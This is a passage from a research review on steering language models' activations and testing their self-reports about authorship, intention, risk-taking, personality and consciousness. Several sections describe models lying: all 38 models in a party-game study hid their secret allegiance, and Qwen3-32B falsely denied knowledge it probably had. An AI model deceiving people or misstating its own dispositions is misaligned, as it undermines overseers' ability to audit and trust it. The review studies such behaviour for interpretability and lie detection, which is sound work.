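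The result for adding the direction is better supported. In Qwen, the real direction made disclaimers more common while the random one made them rarer, so disruption of that kind can't explain the increase. The control also supports the Llama and Gemma results for steering either way, though testing several random directions per model would have made the control more convincing.

Without the template, adding the direction raised the disclaimer rate to at least the level the template produces. Gemma's rate, for example, rose from 52% to 75%, the same as with the template. Maczan takes this as a sign that the direction is closely related to how the template works. But two different causes can produce the same rate, and he did not trace how the template has its effect.

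Removing a model's disclaimer that it lacks feelings is also not the same as making it falsely claim to have them. When Maczan subtracted the disclaimer direction, the frequency of experiential claims mostly stayed the same. The direction for the experiential voice had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 to 0.44 with the disclaimer direction (1 would mean that they were identical). Adding it made experiential claims more common in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen, where the voice was too rare to give a clean direction. Experimenters should therefore count new claims separately from missing denials.

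### Claiming and disowning a text

Authorship is a good subject for these probes because the experimenter can record who wrote each text. In an early experiment of this kind, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*) showed Llama 3 8B one text at a time and asked whether the model had written it. Without steering, the model was only modestly good at telling its own writing from a human's. It answered correctly 52% to 66% of the time on four sets of texts, where guessing would give 50%.

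Researchers built an authorship vector from 290 pairs of texts on which the model had answered correctly both times. They subtracted the average activations for human texts from those for the model's own texts, then removed the parts of the vector that merely favoured answers such as "A", "Yes" or "I". Adding this vector in the middle layers made the model claim every text at the best settings, and subtracting it made the model disown every text, regardless of who had written it. For example, the unsteered model guessed that a journalist had written a news report about election lawsuits, but with the vector added it replied, "I think that I wrote this!"

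A general tendency to agree doesn't explain the effect. On an unrelated task with affirmative and negative answers, adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect, although subtracting it had a modest effect at high steering strengths. When Ackerman and Panickssery removed the vector's direction from the activations, claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%, so the unsteered model seems to use this direction when it judges authorship.

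The vector affects more than authorship. When the steered model was asked for an example of an AI assistant, it described one designed to assist "me (a human)". Asked who Optimus Prime, "a humanoid robot developed by Tesla", was, it chose "I am". This second example is weak because "I am" was option A, and the vector still contained some preference for that letter despite the attempt to remove it. The steered model also picked A when asked for the Roman numeral for one, with V as option A and I as option B. The authorship claims don't depend on this preference, since the model also chose "The author is myself" when it was option B, and answered "Mine" when there were no letters.

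In the experiments so far, the vector could have acted mainly on the model's answer. Ackerman and Panickssery also tried adding it only while the model read the text, not at the point where it answered. They call this "coloring" the text. The model became more likely to claim texts coloured with the vector and less likely to claim texts coloured with its reverse. The method also worked when the model saw two texts and had to answer "1" or "2" to say which one it had written. Neither answer means "yes" or "mine", so a push towards those words can't explain the change in which text it chose.

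This kind of false claim differs from Llama's denial that it is a language model. The coloured text changes how the model represents what it is reading, and its answer follows from that representation. The answer may accurately reflect that representation even though it is wrong about who wrote the text.

The vector may stand for something like "written in the style of a chat assistant" rather than "written by me", with the model inferring from the style that it is the author. The passages that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. Once Ackerman and Panickssery made all the texts the same length, the model could barely tell its own writing from that of other chat models. If the vector does represent style, a steered model that claimed a text by GPT-4 as readily as its own would be making a sensible inference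 from a false impression of the text's style.

### A word the model never chose

Lindsey's prefilled-word experiment, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tests claims about intention as well as authorship. He shows Claude a sentence and asks for the first word that comes to mind. Before Claude can answer, he fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. He then asks whether Claude meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Claude usually says, correctly, that it was an accident.

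Lindsey next runs the same conversation with a "bread" vector added to the activations before the prefilled word. Claude now tends to say it meant the word, and it makes up a reason why bread came to mind. In the paper's "bread" example, Claude then notices that its reason is odd and backs away from it, but Lindsey still counts this as accepting the word. Claude's claim that it meant the word is false, because Lindsey put it there.

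He repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words and measured how often the model called its reply accidental. Injecting the matching word lowered this rate in many models, most of all in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. He compared it with the rate in trials with no injection or with an unrelated word injected, whichever was lower. Injecting the matching word after the prefilled reply, while the model read the question about it, had no similar effect.

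These controls rule out the simpler explanations. If the vector just made the model agreeable, an unrelated word should work as well. If it just made the model more likely to mention bread, injecting it during the question should work at least as well as injecting it earlier.

Lindsey argues that, to decide whether it meant to say "bread", the model has to estimate how likely it was to say so. It could do this by rereading the conversation and working out what it would have said, or by looking back at the activations in which it had already predicted its next word. The words before the reply are the same with and without the injection, so a model that relied only on those words should give the same answer in both cases. Claude's answer changed, which suggests that it used its earlier activations.

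Lindsey therefore takes a false claim as evidence for a working form of introspection. In his reading, the model checks a record of its earlier intention and reports the contents, but the experimenter has altered that record. This is more plausible because he recorded the vector when the model was about to talk about bread, so it may resemble a plan to say the word.

Alternatively, the injection may only have made bread seem relevant to the conversation, so that the word no longer looked out of place, without creating anything like an intention. The model would then be checking whether a reply fits what came before, as it might for any speaker. Lindsey suggests a similar mechanism, in which a circuit compares the reply with earlier activations to estimate how likely it was. He notes that such a check would help a model predict text in general.

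On both readings, the model used its earlier activations and not just the words. The readings differ on whether those activations represent "I am about to say bread" or "bread belongs here". Lindsey confirmed that the model could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection had not replaced what it read. But this doesn't settle which reading is right, because a person can also read a sentence correctly while having bread in mind for some other reason.

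Ackerman and Panickssery's results offer a little evidence against a general likelihood check. They saw almost no relationship between how predictable a text was to Llama 3 8B and whether the model judged the text to be its own, even though relying on predictability would usually have given better answers. But Llama 3 8B is much smaller than Claude Opus 4.1, and it was judging whole passages from outside the conversation, so it had no earlier predictions to look up.

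Changing the speaker would separate the two readings better. The experimenter could inject the vector as usual, then have the user blurt out "bread" and ask Claude whether the user meant to say it. If the injection made Claude just as willing to call the user's word intentional as its own, Claude would probably be judging what fits the conversation. If the injection affected only Claude's judgments of its own replies, Lindsey's reading would be much stronger. A second version could inject "butter" before a prefilled "bread", which would make "bread" seem relevant without giving Claude a plan to say it.

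## Steering risk-taking and personality: what the model says and what it does

An experimenter can check a claim like "I take risks" only against the model's behaviour, unlike a claim about who wrote a text, which can be looked up. Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether steering with a single vector would change both how a model describes its appetite for risk and how it gambles. In the four open models they studied (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B), the answer depended on what they had built the vector from.

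### Four sources of vectors

The team used nine methods of building a vector, which fall into four groups.

- **Task instructions** are texts about the game. One vector contrasts "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" with an order to be extremely cautious. Another contrasts an intention to follow a "gain-seeking" strategy with an intention to follow a "loss-averse" one.
- **Own choices** involve no description of risk. The team ranked 32 versions of a card game by how many cards the model itself expected to turn over, then subtracted the average activations for the 16 cautious ones from those for the 16 bold ones. A variant trained a simple classifier on 60 versions.
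- **Risk dispositions** describe a person, for example someone who goes skydiving without hesitation, as opposed to someone who avoids dangerous sports. One of these three vectors follows Anthropic's recipe for persona vectors.
- **Big Five profiles** describe a person without mentioning risk. The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Research on people has linked risk-taking to high openness and extraversion and low scores on the other three, so the team contrasted that profile with its opposite.

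In the card game, the model learns how many of 32 face-down cards are loss cards, what the other cards earn and what a loss costs. It then says how many cards it would turn over. In the balloon game, it says in advance how many times it would pump a balloon that bursts at an unknown point. The team scored the probabilities of the possible answers instead of sampling one:

card score = log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer)

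They scored two questionnaires in the same way, comparing high ratings with low ones. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". Sixteen of them are worded in reverse, which limits yes-bias. DOSPERT asks how likely the respondent is to do 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income at the horse races. It has no reversed items, so yes-bias could look like an appetite for risk.

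Effects below are in control standard deviations, the unit introduced earlier, which is based on random directions. The threshold is 3.5 because there are only eight of these directions, and with a sample that small, a 99% range extends about 3.5 standard deviations on either side of the average. Each effect combines 20 versions of the experiment, which use different wordings, layers and unrelated roles in the prompt, such as a make-up artist.

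### Words without deeds, and deeds without words

A cell in these results is one method tested in one model on one game or questionnaire.

| Source of the vector | Gambling: cells past the threshold | Gambling: median effect | Self-report: median effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five Inventory, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
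| Risk dispositions | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions of people changed self-report in 31 of 40 cells and gambling in none of 40.

Stronger steering did not close the gap between what the models said and what they did. At doses from half to eight times the main one, the average effect of the trait descriptions on gambling stayed between 0.0 and 1.3 control standard deviations. A few cells passed the threshold at higher doses, but not all in the same direction. Qwen became more cautious at cards under vectors meant to make it bolder, while some models pumped the balloon more. A weak but general tendency to take risks should not produce that pattern.

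Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models the same descriptions as prompts, which had a median of 11 times the effect of steering at the main dose. For the trait descriptions, gambling accounted for a median of 15% of the combined shift in gambling and self-report. They take this as evidence that the gap doesn't depend on steering being weak. But prompting did shift gambling somewhat, and never in the wrong direction. Even at the highest dose, the thrill-seeking vector had at most 7% of its prompt's effect on gambling. So the result of zero in 40 cells applies to the vectors, and a model that reads the same description may gamble slightly more.

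The own-choice result is poor evidence that steering makes a model reckless and that the model fails to detect the change, because the vectors kept only 7% of their effect on the game they did not come from. A model that turns over more cards but pumps the balloon no more than before has changed only in how it plays the card game, and it may be right not to call itself a risk-taker.

### Why task instructions seemed to move both

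Only task instructions changed both gambling and self-report, though much of their effect on gambling came from cues about quantity.

To isolate these cues, the team built a vector from the sentence "Always turn over many cards" and the same sentence with "few" in place of "many". This vector shifted the card score by 2.9, while the vector from the risk command shifted it by 1.9. In all four models, the risk command's vector was also more similar to this quantity vector than to the vector from the stated intentions, even though the risk command and the stated intentions were both about taking risks.

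The team then removed all twelve shortcut directions from the task-instruction vectors, which left 32% of their effect on gambling (95% interval 18% to 47%). Quantity cues accounted for most of the loss, while removing only the directions for rating format left the effect intact. The 32% is the highest estimate; averaging the vectors in other ways gives 14% or 17%. Under every estimate, the remaining effect never passed the threshold, even at eight times the main dose.

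The correction may remove part of what it is supposed to protect, because turning over many cards is arguably what taking risks means in this game. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that quantity cues may express part of the intended strategy. However, the own-choice vectors kept 74% of their effect after the same correction, so a vector can make a model bet more without relying mainly on these cues.

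The corrected task-instruction vectors may be the study's best example of self-report changing without a matching change in behaviour. At the main dose, they still shifted self-report by an average of 20.9 control standard deviations, but gambling by only 1.2.

### Separate directions

Vectors that change the questionnaire answers mostly point in different directions from vectors that change the bets, whereas they should point in similar directions if one internal disposition drove both. The absolute cosine similarity between vectors that affect the same outcome was on average 0.41 higher than between vectors that affect different outcomes, which were nearly at right angles. The significance test adds little, because with so few vectors its p-value could not fall below 0.048. The evidence is the size of the gap and its appearance in all four models.

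A small overlap between two vectors can still matter, so the team also removed it. The gambling vectors kept 92% to 97% of their effect without the part they shared with the self-report vectors. In the opposite test, the task-instruction vectors kept all of their effect on self-report.

The two kinds of trait description, risk dispositions and Big Five profiles, had more in common with each other. After the team removed the directions from all the other sources that move self-report, risk dispositions kept 7% of their effect and Big Five profiles kept 33%. Text about skydiving and text about being outgoing and careless seem to change the questionnaire answers largely through shared components. Both could be moving the model towards the same sort of brash character. That would fit a change of character better than leakage of words about risk.

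Two directions that are separate where the experimenter adds them may not stay separate in the model's later computation. When the team removed the other groups' directions from the model's own activations at every layer, steering effects fell much more. For example, the effect of own choices on gambling fell to 40%. Some of this drop may reflect damage to the model's ability to answer at all. Removing the twelve shortcut directions from the activations abolished self-report steering, while removing twelve random ones did not. However, removing the shortcut directions also changed the unsteered answers.

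These results cover only the directions that nine methods found. They make it unlikely that ordinary descriptions of a risk-taker lead to a common source for what these models say about their risk-taking and how they act, but a different method could still find one.

### Setting word against deed

Because the directions are nearly independent, an experimenter can combine them. The team took a vector B that changes gambling and a vector S that changes self-report, and mixed them with a weight β between 0.3 and 0.7:

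v = normalise[(1 − β)B ± βS]

Steering with the plus sign moved gambling and self-report in the same direction in 91% of cases. Steering with the minus sign moved them in opposite directions in 77% of cases, ranging from 69% in OLMo to 89% in Qwen.

Those percentages count only the direction of each change, so a tiny shift counts as much as a large one, and chance would give about 50%. They also exclude Qwen and OLMo on DOSPERT, where the self-report vectors failed to raise the models' claimed appetite for risk. Including those cases lowers the 77% to about 70%.

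With the combination, raising β from 0.3 to 0.7 increased contradictions from 66% to 87% but cut the effect on the card game from 42.4 to 8.8 control standard deviations. About as many models overstated their risk-taking as understated it. Understatement would matter more to an auditor, because the model describes itself as more cautious while betting more. Producing understatement this way requires access to the model's activations.

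### Are the claims false?

Whether steering made these models say something false depends first on what they said. The Big Five Inventory does not mention risk, and the researchers used a formula to derive a risk profile from the models' answers. A model that rates itself as more talkative and less reliable has therefore not claimed to be a risk-taker. The appropriate test of its claim to be talkative is how much it talks.

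DOSPERT covers risk, but the evidence from it is weaker. Steering with the thrill-seeking vector or one of the Big Five vectors did not make Qwen or OLMo answer that they were more willing to take risks. Dividing effects by the spread of random directions also did not make the models comparable on this questionnaire, and Kocielnik and colleagues describe its pooled effects as the weakest in the set.

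Its questions are also about human activities, such as betting income on a horse. A model has no income, so its answer must be hypothetical or belong to a character it is playing, and a card game can't show that such an answer is false. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) identifies a related weakness, item transparency, meaning that respondents can tell what a question is meant to measure. A steered model might then answer as a risk-taker would without any change in how it makes decisions.

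If a vector greatly increases betting in the card game but barely affects play in the balloon game, neither game is a good measure of risk-taking in general. Kocielnik and colleagues note a similar pattern in people. Their answers agree across risk questionnaires but correlate only weakly with their behaviour in gambling tasks, yet few would conclude from this that people's accounts of their own risk-taking are generally false.

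Reading answers from token probabilities raises two further problems. First, a shift can be reliable but small. On the Big Five Inventory, scores differed by 0.15 to 0.44 in log-odds between the reversed and normal steering vectors. A change of 0.44 would raise a model's probability of giving a high rating from 50% to 61%, and many such models would write the same answer as before. Second, the threshold may be easier to pass than it looks, because the procedure scales each vector by how much activations normally vary along it. A random direction could be shorter than a trait vector at the same dose, which would make the trait vector's effect look larger. That would weaken the self-report results but make the lack of effect on gambling more convincing.

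The other problem is that the model can't reason in text before it answers. For cards and both questionnaires, nearly all of the probability fell on valid answers, but for the balloon game only about 4% did, because the models rarely replied with a bare number. The team compared answers within that 4%. A steered model that could reason in text first might choose a riskier bet, as an agent that works this way could do in real use.

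### Trait vectors that do change conduct

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5 7B from answers to moral dilemmas under altruistic and selfish prompts. The model then decided how much of $100 to give another player and briefly justified its choice. Steering with the vector raised its average gift from $15 to $55. So a trait vector can change what a model does, at least for generosity.

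The results for forgiveness were different. As Sun and Zhang increased the steering strength, a judge model rated the answers as more forgiving, but the model's choices became less forgiving in a game about trusting a partner who had previously cheated. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and cautiously sent about $30. So even when a trait vector affects a model's behaviour, what the model writes isn't a reliable guide to the direction of the change.

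Other work also finds effects on behaviour. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) steers features related to personality and reports that models' results on tests of social ability change in ways that resemble findings in people. For instance, raising openness improved persuasion but made models worse at managing responsibilities. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) varies a trait from low to high and finds that gifts in the same $100 game increase with two of the three traits tested.

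The closest comparison for risk itself is *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025). The researchers had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between two gambles, and after each choice they kept the chosen gamble and replaced the other. They used these choices to estimate the model's preference for every possible gamble with outcomes of $0, $50 and $100. They then fitted a regression that predicts this preference from the model's activations, and used its coefficients as the steering vector. This vector shifted choices such as a sure $3,000 against an 80% chance of $4,000, while a vector built from words about risk and safety had little effect.

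That agrees with the finding that vectors built from a model's own choices steer gambling better than vectors built from descriptions. But Zhu and colleagues also found that their vector carried over to other tasks, including rating how risky real events are, such as cheating in an exam. Kocielnik and colleagues' own-choice vectors barely carried over from the card game to the balloon game. Zhu and colleagues' regression may have found something more general because it used thousands of choices between varied gambles rather than one game. Their test was also more lenient, because they picked the best layer separately for each task, layer 39 for gambles and layer 8 for ratings. The ratings were also judgements about events, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's description of itself followed its choices.

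The trait-vector results show false self-attribution in a narrow sense. The vectors made models describe themselves as bolder without making them bolder in two games. The questionnaires are therefore not a good guide to behaviour in those games, though the models may still have been right about other things the questionnaires asked.

### When the prompt supplies a character

A self-description that steering can shift by a small amount may also be easy to shift back. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, tested this with Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, from Tony Soprano to Hermione Granger, explaining each answer. That gave them a score and a description for every character. They then recorded the model's activations as it answered ordinary questions in line with each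 description, and fitted a straight line for each trait and layer:

s = w·a + b

Here, s is the trait score, a is the average activation for characters with that score, and b is a constant. The fitted weights w are the steering vector. Unlike subtracting one extreme from the other, this fit also uses every score in between.

Researchers tested the extraversion vector by giving the model ten statements, five outgoing and five reserved, and asking it to pick the five that suited it best. This forced choice rules out yes-bias. With the best vector, the choices moved steadily from reserved to outgoing as steering strength increased. Half of the statements came from the questionnaire used to derive the vector, which makes the test less independent. Directions obtained by two other methods did not steer the choices reliably, so adding just any vector was not enough to produce the shift.

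When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any dose, and the model kept choosing statements that fitted the description. Kocielnik and colleagues found that effects persisted when the prompt gave the model an unrelated job. The difference may be that a job such as make-up artist doesn't specify whether someone is outgoing, while a character description does. If so, steering mainly changes how the model describes itself where the prompt leaves a trait unspecified. A deployed model could then have a steered trait but not report it, because its system prompt already describes its character.

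Frising and Balcells saw little change in open-ended answers, for example when the model described a difficult decision or dealt with an unhappy customer. This looks like the same gap between what the model says about itself and what it does, but the evidence is weaker. They read the answers without measuring them numerically, and they note that personality might show only faintly in such texts. Extraversion also doesn't obviously imply a different reply to an unhappy customer.

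### The same gap without steering

Researchers had found this gap before anyone looked for it with steering. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told twelve chat models to be agreeable or self-controlled, and the models' questionnaire answers changed to match. But agreeable personas had little consistent effect on how often models gave in to a user's opinion, and self-controlled personas had no reliable effect on how many cards they turned over in a risk-taking task. Without a persona, only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction known from people, which is close to chance.

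Broad traits predict particular actions poorly in people as well, so the problem might be the questions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked eleven models how they intended to act in the task they were about to do, such as whether they would turn over cards carefully. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across three tasks, about as well as intentions do in people. Big Five scores still did not predict behaviour. For the card game alone, the correlation was only 0.22, and it fell to 0.12 when the questions and the game were in separate conversations.

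The drop was larger for giving in to the user's opinion, from 0.47 to −0.07. The models described themselves in much the same way in both set-ups, but behaved differently when their own answers were no longer in view. The earlier agreement therefore came at least partly from models acting on what they had just written. This supports the choice to keep questionnaires and games apart in the steering experiments. It also suggests that asking a steered model how many cards it intends to turn over would be a fairer question, because its play in the card game could directly contradict its answer.

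Self-reports failed to match behaviour even on a questionnaire written for language models, though the human vocabulary of other questionnaires may still contribute to the mismatch. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, and its answers were very consistent. Yet the answers correlated at only 0.09 on average with how 151 people rated samples of the models' writing. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40. For caution, on which the human raters were most reliable, the correlation was −0.14.

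Contreras also had three language models judge the same samples. Models' self-reports of how responsive and helpful they seemed correlated at 0.53 with these judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's ratings. Experimenters often use a judge model to decide whether steering has produced a trait, as Sun and Zhang did. If the judge and the tested model associate a trait with similar language, the judge may rate the model's claims as matching its behaviour when a person reading the same answers would not.

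## Roleplay and deception features and claims of experience

An experimenter can check a model's claim "I take risks" against how it plays cards, but has no comparable measurement for "I am conscious" and so can't score that claim as true or false. The experimenter can still change how often a model makes the claim and see whether answers that can be checked change with it. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) took the first of these steps with Llama 3.3 70B in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. Oddly, the model claimed to be conscious more often when they turned down features for deception and roleplay, and less often when they turned them up.

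### What the steering did

The researchers first prompted the model to focus on its own focus, stay with the present state and keep feeding its output back into its input. The prompt did not use the word "you" or mention consciousness. After the model replied, the researchers asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and requested an honest, direct answer.

To steer, they used a sparse autoencoder from the company Goodfire and picked six features by topic. Three have labels about acting a part:

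- "Characters pretending or feigning behavior"
- "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona"
- "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature"

The other three have labels about deceiving people, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". While the model generated text, the researchers added a multiple of one feature's direction, from −0.6 (suppression) to +0.6 (amplification), with ten runs at each strength. In a second version, they combined two to four of the features at the higher strengths and ran 50 trials with the features suppressed and 50 with them amplified. The model said it was conscious in 96% of the suppression trials and 16% of the amplification trials.

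The project page by Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) gives results for each feature and dose. Without steering, the answer was yes in 30% of runs. This baseline is the same for all six features, so it probably comes from a single set of ten runs, and the true rate could be from about 7% to 65%. That wide range makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from suppression and how much from amplification.

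At the three strongest doses, suppressing the features about acting a part produced a "yes" in 90% of runs, and suppressing those about deceiving people produced one in 71%. Suppressing the feature for concealing an artificial nature produced one in all 30 runs. If suppression worked by making the model honest, the features about deception should presumably have had the largest effect. The comparison is weak evidence, because Berg and colleagues did not plan it and each percentage rests on 90 runs.

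### Why performance would predict the opposite

Chat models might claim to be conscious because the prompt seems to call for it. Berg and colleagues argue that, if so, amplifying roleplay features should make the models claim consciousness more often, but it made them claim it less often. They suggest that the models may be roleplaying when they deny having experiences, and add that the denials sound like the same trained script across models.

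The researchers tested several other explanations. One was that suppression had switched off what the model learned from human feedback, which teaches chat models to avoid certain content and perhaps to deny being conscious. They steered the same features while asking for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, and a judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5. With the features suppressed, every average was between 1.00 and 1.35. The largest difference was in toxicity, which was higher under amplification (2.05) than under suppression (1.00). Suppression therefore didn't make the model generally less restrained, at least not enough to show on these prompts.

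They also repeated the steering in three comparison conditions, with 20 trials each. One prompt asked for a history of the Roman Empire, one asked for ideas about consciousness, and in the third condition the model got the question with no preparation. It reported no experience in any of these trials. This is good evidence against a simple yes-bias, since a model that agreed to everything would have agreed here too. A narrower bias is still possible, like the one behind steered Qwen's claims to have hands.

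The same result counts against the suggestion that the denials are roleplay. The scripted denials that Berg and colleagues cite come from these comparison prompts. If they were an act, suppressing the features should have stopped them, but Llama kept denying experience. One could answer that the model has experiences only while it attends to itself, so its denials at other times are true. But in that case those denials aren't roleplay, and their scripted wording isn't evidence of an act.

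The paper's main evidence that the features control honesty comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. A judge model rated 44% of the answers truthful when the features were suppressed and 20% when they were amplified, and suppression gave more truthful answers in 28 of the 29 categories compared. The paper gives no score without steering. If unsteered Llama scores well above 44% under the same judge, then suppression also made it less truthful, and the features are not a simple control for honesty. Even a real gain in honesty might not carry over to claims of experience, because a model can learn from its training texts that a popular belief is wrong, but not whether it is conscious.

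Berg and colleagues also argue against roleplay using results from GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which they could prompt but not steer. When asked for five adjectives describing their current state, these models gave more similar lists after the self-referential prompt than after the others. The average cosine similarity was 0.657, compared with 0.628 after the history prompt and 0.587 after the one about consciousness. Berg and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with roleplay, because separately trained models should invent different roles. But models that echoed the prompt would also give similar lists. The prompt had told every model to focus on the present state in a feedback loop, and the adjectives included "focused", "present" and "recursive".

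Berg and colleagues also raise the possibility, which their argument can't exclude, that a model imitates human descriptions of experience without representing this as an act. A roleplay feature would then have nothing to do with the claim. The argument depends, too, on which character the model is playing. If the helpful assistant is itself a character that denies having feelings, amplifying roleplay could strengthen the denial. Steering that reduces claims of experience is therefore compatible with both an honest model and one that plays the assistant with more conviction.

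### Two claims that can be checked

The paper, including its appendix of control analyses, reports no test of whether Llama claimed to be playing a character, or claimed to be human or to have a body. An evaluator could mark either claim as true or false. The paper also reports no steering with an unrelated feature, so a reader can't tell how much any disturbance of the same size would have changed the answers.

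To test the roleplay claim, an experimenter could ask Llama to convert a recipe to metric units, amplify the feature for active roleplay, and ask the model whether it is playing a character. In other trials, the prompt would assign the model a character, so the correct answer would be yes. The experimenter would also count how often amplification made the model behave like a character, such as by giving itself a name and a past, as Qwen did when it was steered and called itself Dr. Elara Quinn.

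If the amplified model kept converting cups to millilitres but said it was playing a part, that would be false self-attribution, and the feature would appear to make the model talk about acting. If the model took on characters more often and said so, the feature's label would be accurate, as the argument from performance requires. If amplification changed neither the model's behaviour nor its claims, there would be no reason to expect it to increase performance.

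This test needs a narrow meaning of "roleplay". *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung's philosophical draft on roleplay and deception in language models, describes several views on which the word means different things. On one view, everything a chat model says is roleplay, so "I am playing a character" could never be false. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking whether the model is playing a character other than the default assistant. Berger and Dung also doubt that a single internal marker could cover every kind of roleplay, which is a reason to test all six features separately.

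The second test suppresses the roleplay and deception features. After the same self-referential prompt, the experimenter would ask whether the model is human, whether it has hands and where it was born. A model that has only stopped lying should still deny having hands or a human birth. If "I have hands" became more common along with "I am conscious", suppression would seem to weaken denials about the self in general, and the 96% would be little evidence about experience. The questions have to follow the self-referential prompt because steering changed the answers about consciousness only in that setting.

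### "A fabrication of awareness"

In some of the amplified answers printed in the paper, the model does more than answer no. In one, it calls its words "a fabrication of awareness". In another, it describes itself as a machine designed to "maintain the illusion of awareness", and in a third, it says it denies being aware because it was trained to.

Leakage explains the third answer with fewer assumptions than the idea that the denials are an act, although the answer reads like a confession and fits that idea too. If steering makes the model mention pretence, the easiest way to do so in an answer about its own awareness is to call that awareness fake, and a sentence saying so naturally begins with "no". The model could give this answer without having examined its awareness or its training.

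If this is right, the same words should appear in answers about other subjects. An experimenter could ask the amplified model whether the user's last message was sincere, or whether a nurse in a short story is really tired. If the model described fakery there too, it would be talking about its steered topic, as Golden Gate Claude did about the bridge.

Leakage explains the effect of suppression less well, because removing talk of pretence wouldn't by itself make the model answer "yes", though the earlier conversation might. Before the question, the model has written a passage about attending to its own attention, and "yes" is a natural continuation of it. Some of the suppressed answers read like more of that passage, for example "Focus on the present state. Yes." If the model was also steered while writing the passage, the text before the question differed between suppression and amplification.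 Running the text-only control on passages from both conditions would show how much that difference affects the answers.

### How far to trust the labels

The argument from performance relies on the features' labels, which are only hypotheses about what the features represent. A feature labelled "tactical deception" could activate on a text about military decoys even if the text itself isn't deceptive, and a model could lie in a sentence that never mentions deception.

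In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked at deception-related features while models were lying. They wrote the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads one side. The other players demand to know its allegiance, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models tested lied at least once, though some played only a few times. In Google's Gemma, features labelled "deception and betrayal" or "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies. The only feature that activated reliably had a label about secrecy.

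The team then steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's tool, as Berg and colleagues had. In the game, the model was secretly the "Slugmaster" but kept claiming to be a Snail. It went on lying whether the team turned the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" down to −1 or up to +1. One of the six features in the consciousness experiment has the same label. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool could suppress a topic.

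DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their samples are small. A lie that the rules of a game reward may also differ internally from other lies. So the experiment undermines the explanation that suppression works by removing deception, but it doesn't refute the large effect on claims of consciousness. The explanation is in doubt because the model still told an obvious lie under stronger steering of what seems to be the same feature.

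A second problem with suppression is that subtracting 0.6 times a feature's direction can do more than switch the feature off, because a feature's activation is never negative. If the feature was already inactive when Llama denied being conscious, the steering pushed the activations in a direction that the label doesn't describe. Berg and colleagues report how the answers changed with steering strength, but not how active the six features were during ordinary denials. If the features were inactive, it would be hard to argue that the denials were deceptive in the labels' sense.

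Models may still carry some trace of their own dishonesty. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained classifiers to detect lies by Gemma-2-27B and found that they generally worked about as well on sparse autoencoder features as on the raw activations. A classifier learns from many features at once and doesn't need them to be labelled. DeLeeuw and colleagues also found that unlabelled features, taken together, separated answers that carried out insider trades from answers that refused. However, the most informative features in their labelled set concerned topics such as trade execution and securities regulation, so the separation may reflect what the answers were about.

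### Whether the denials are sincere

If Llama is lying when it says it isn't conscious, its activations might show it. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, looked for such a sign in eight open models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. They asked the models 51 general questions about themselves, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", and the same questions about humans and about language models in general. They then used truth classifiers, linear probes trained to tell from the activations whether the correct answer to a question is "yes".

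A classifier like this can easily learn to predict what the model is about to say instead of what is true. To prevent this, Kaiser and Enderby also trained it on runs in which the model was told to answer "yes" to everything or "no" to everything. They added questions that training may lead chat models to answer falsely, such as whether they know how to make illegal drugs. In a later test on new topics, including fraud and hacking, Qwen3-32B denied knowledge that it very probably had. The classifier still gave "yes" a probability close to one, so it can detect at least one kind of trained denial.

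It found no such mismatch for consciousness. The models said that humans were conscious and that they themselves were not, and the classifier's results mostly matched both answers. Two other types of classifier gave less clear results when the questions contained a "not". They also followed the model's output when it was told to answer "yes", and they failed to detect the false denials of knowledge, so Kaiser and Enderby rely on the first type.

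They also tried a self-referential prompt like the one in the steering experiment. The table gives the average probability of "yes", first in the model's answer and then according to the classifier.

| Model and prompt | Itself: answer | Itself: classifier | Humans: answer | Humans: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary | 5% | 11% | 96% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B, self-referential | 31% | 5% | 68% | 65% |
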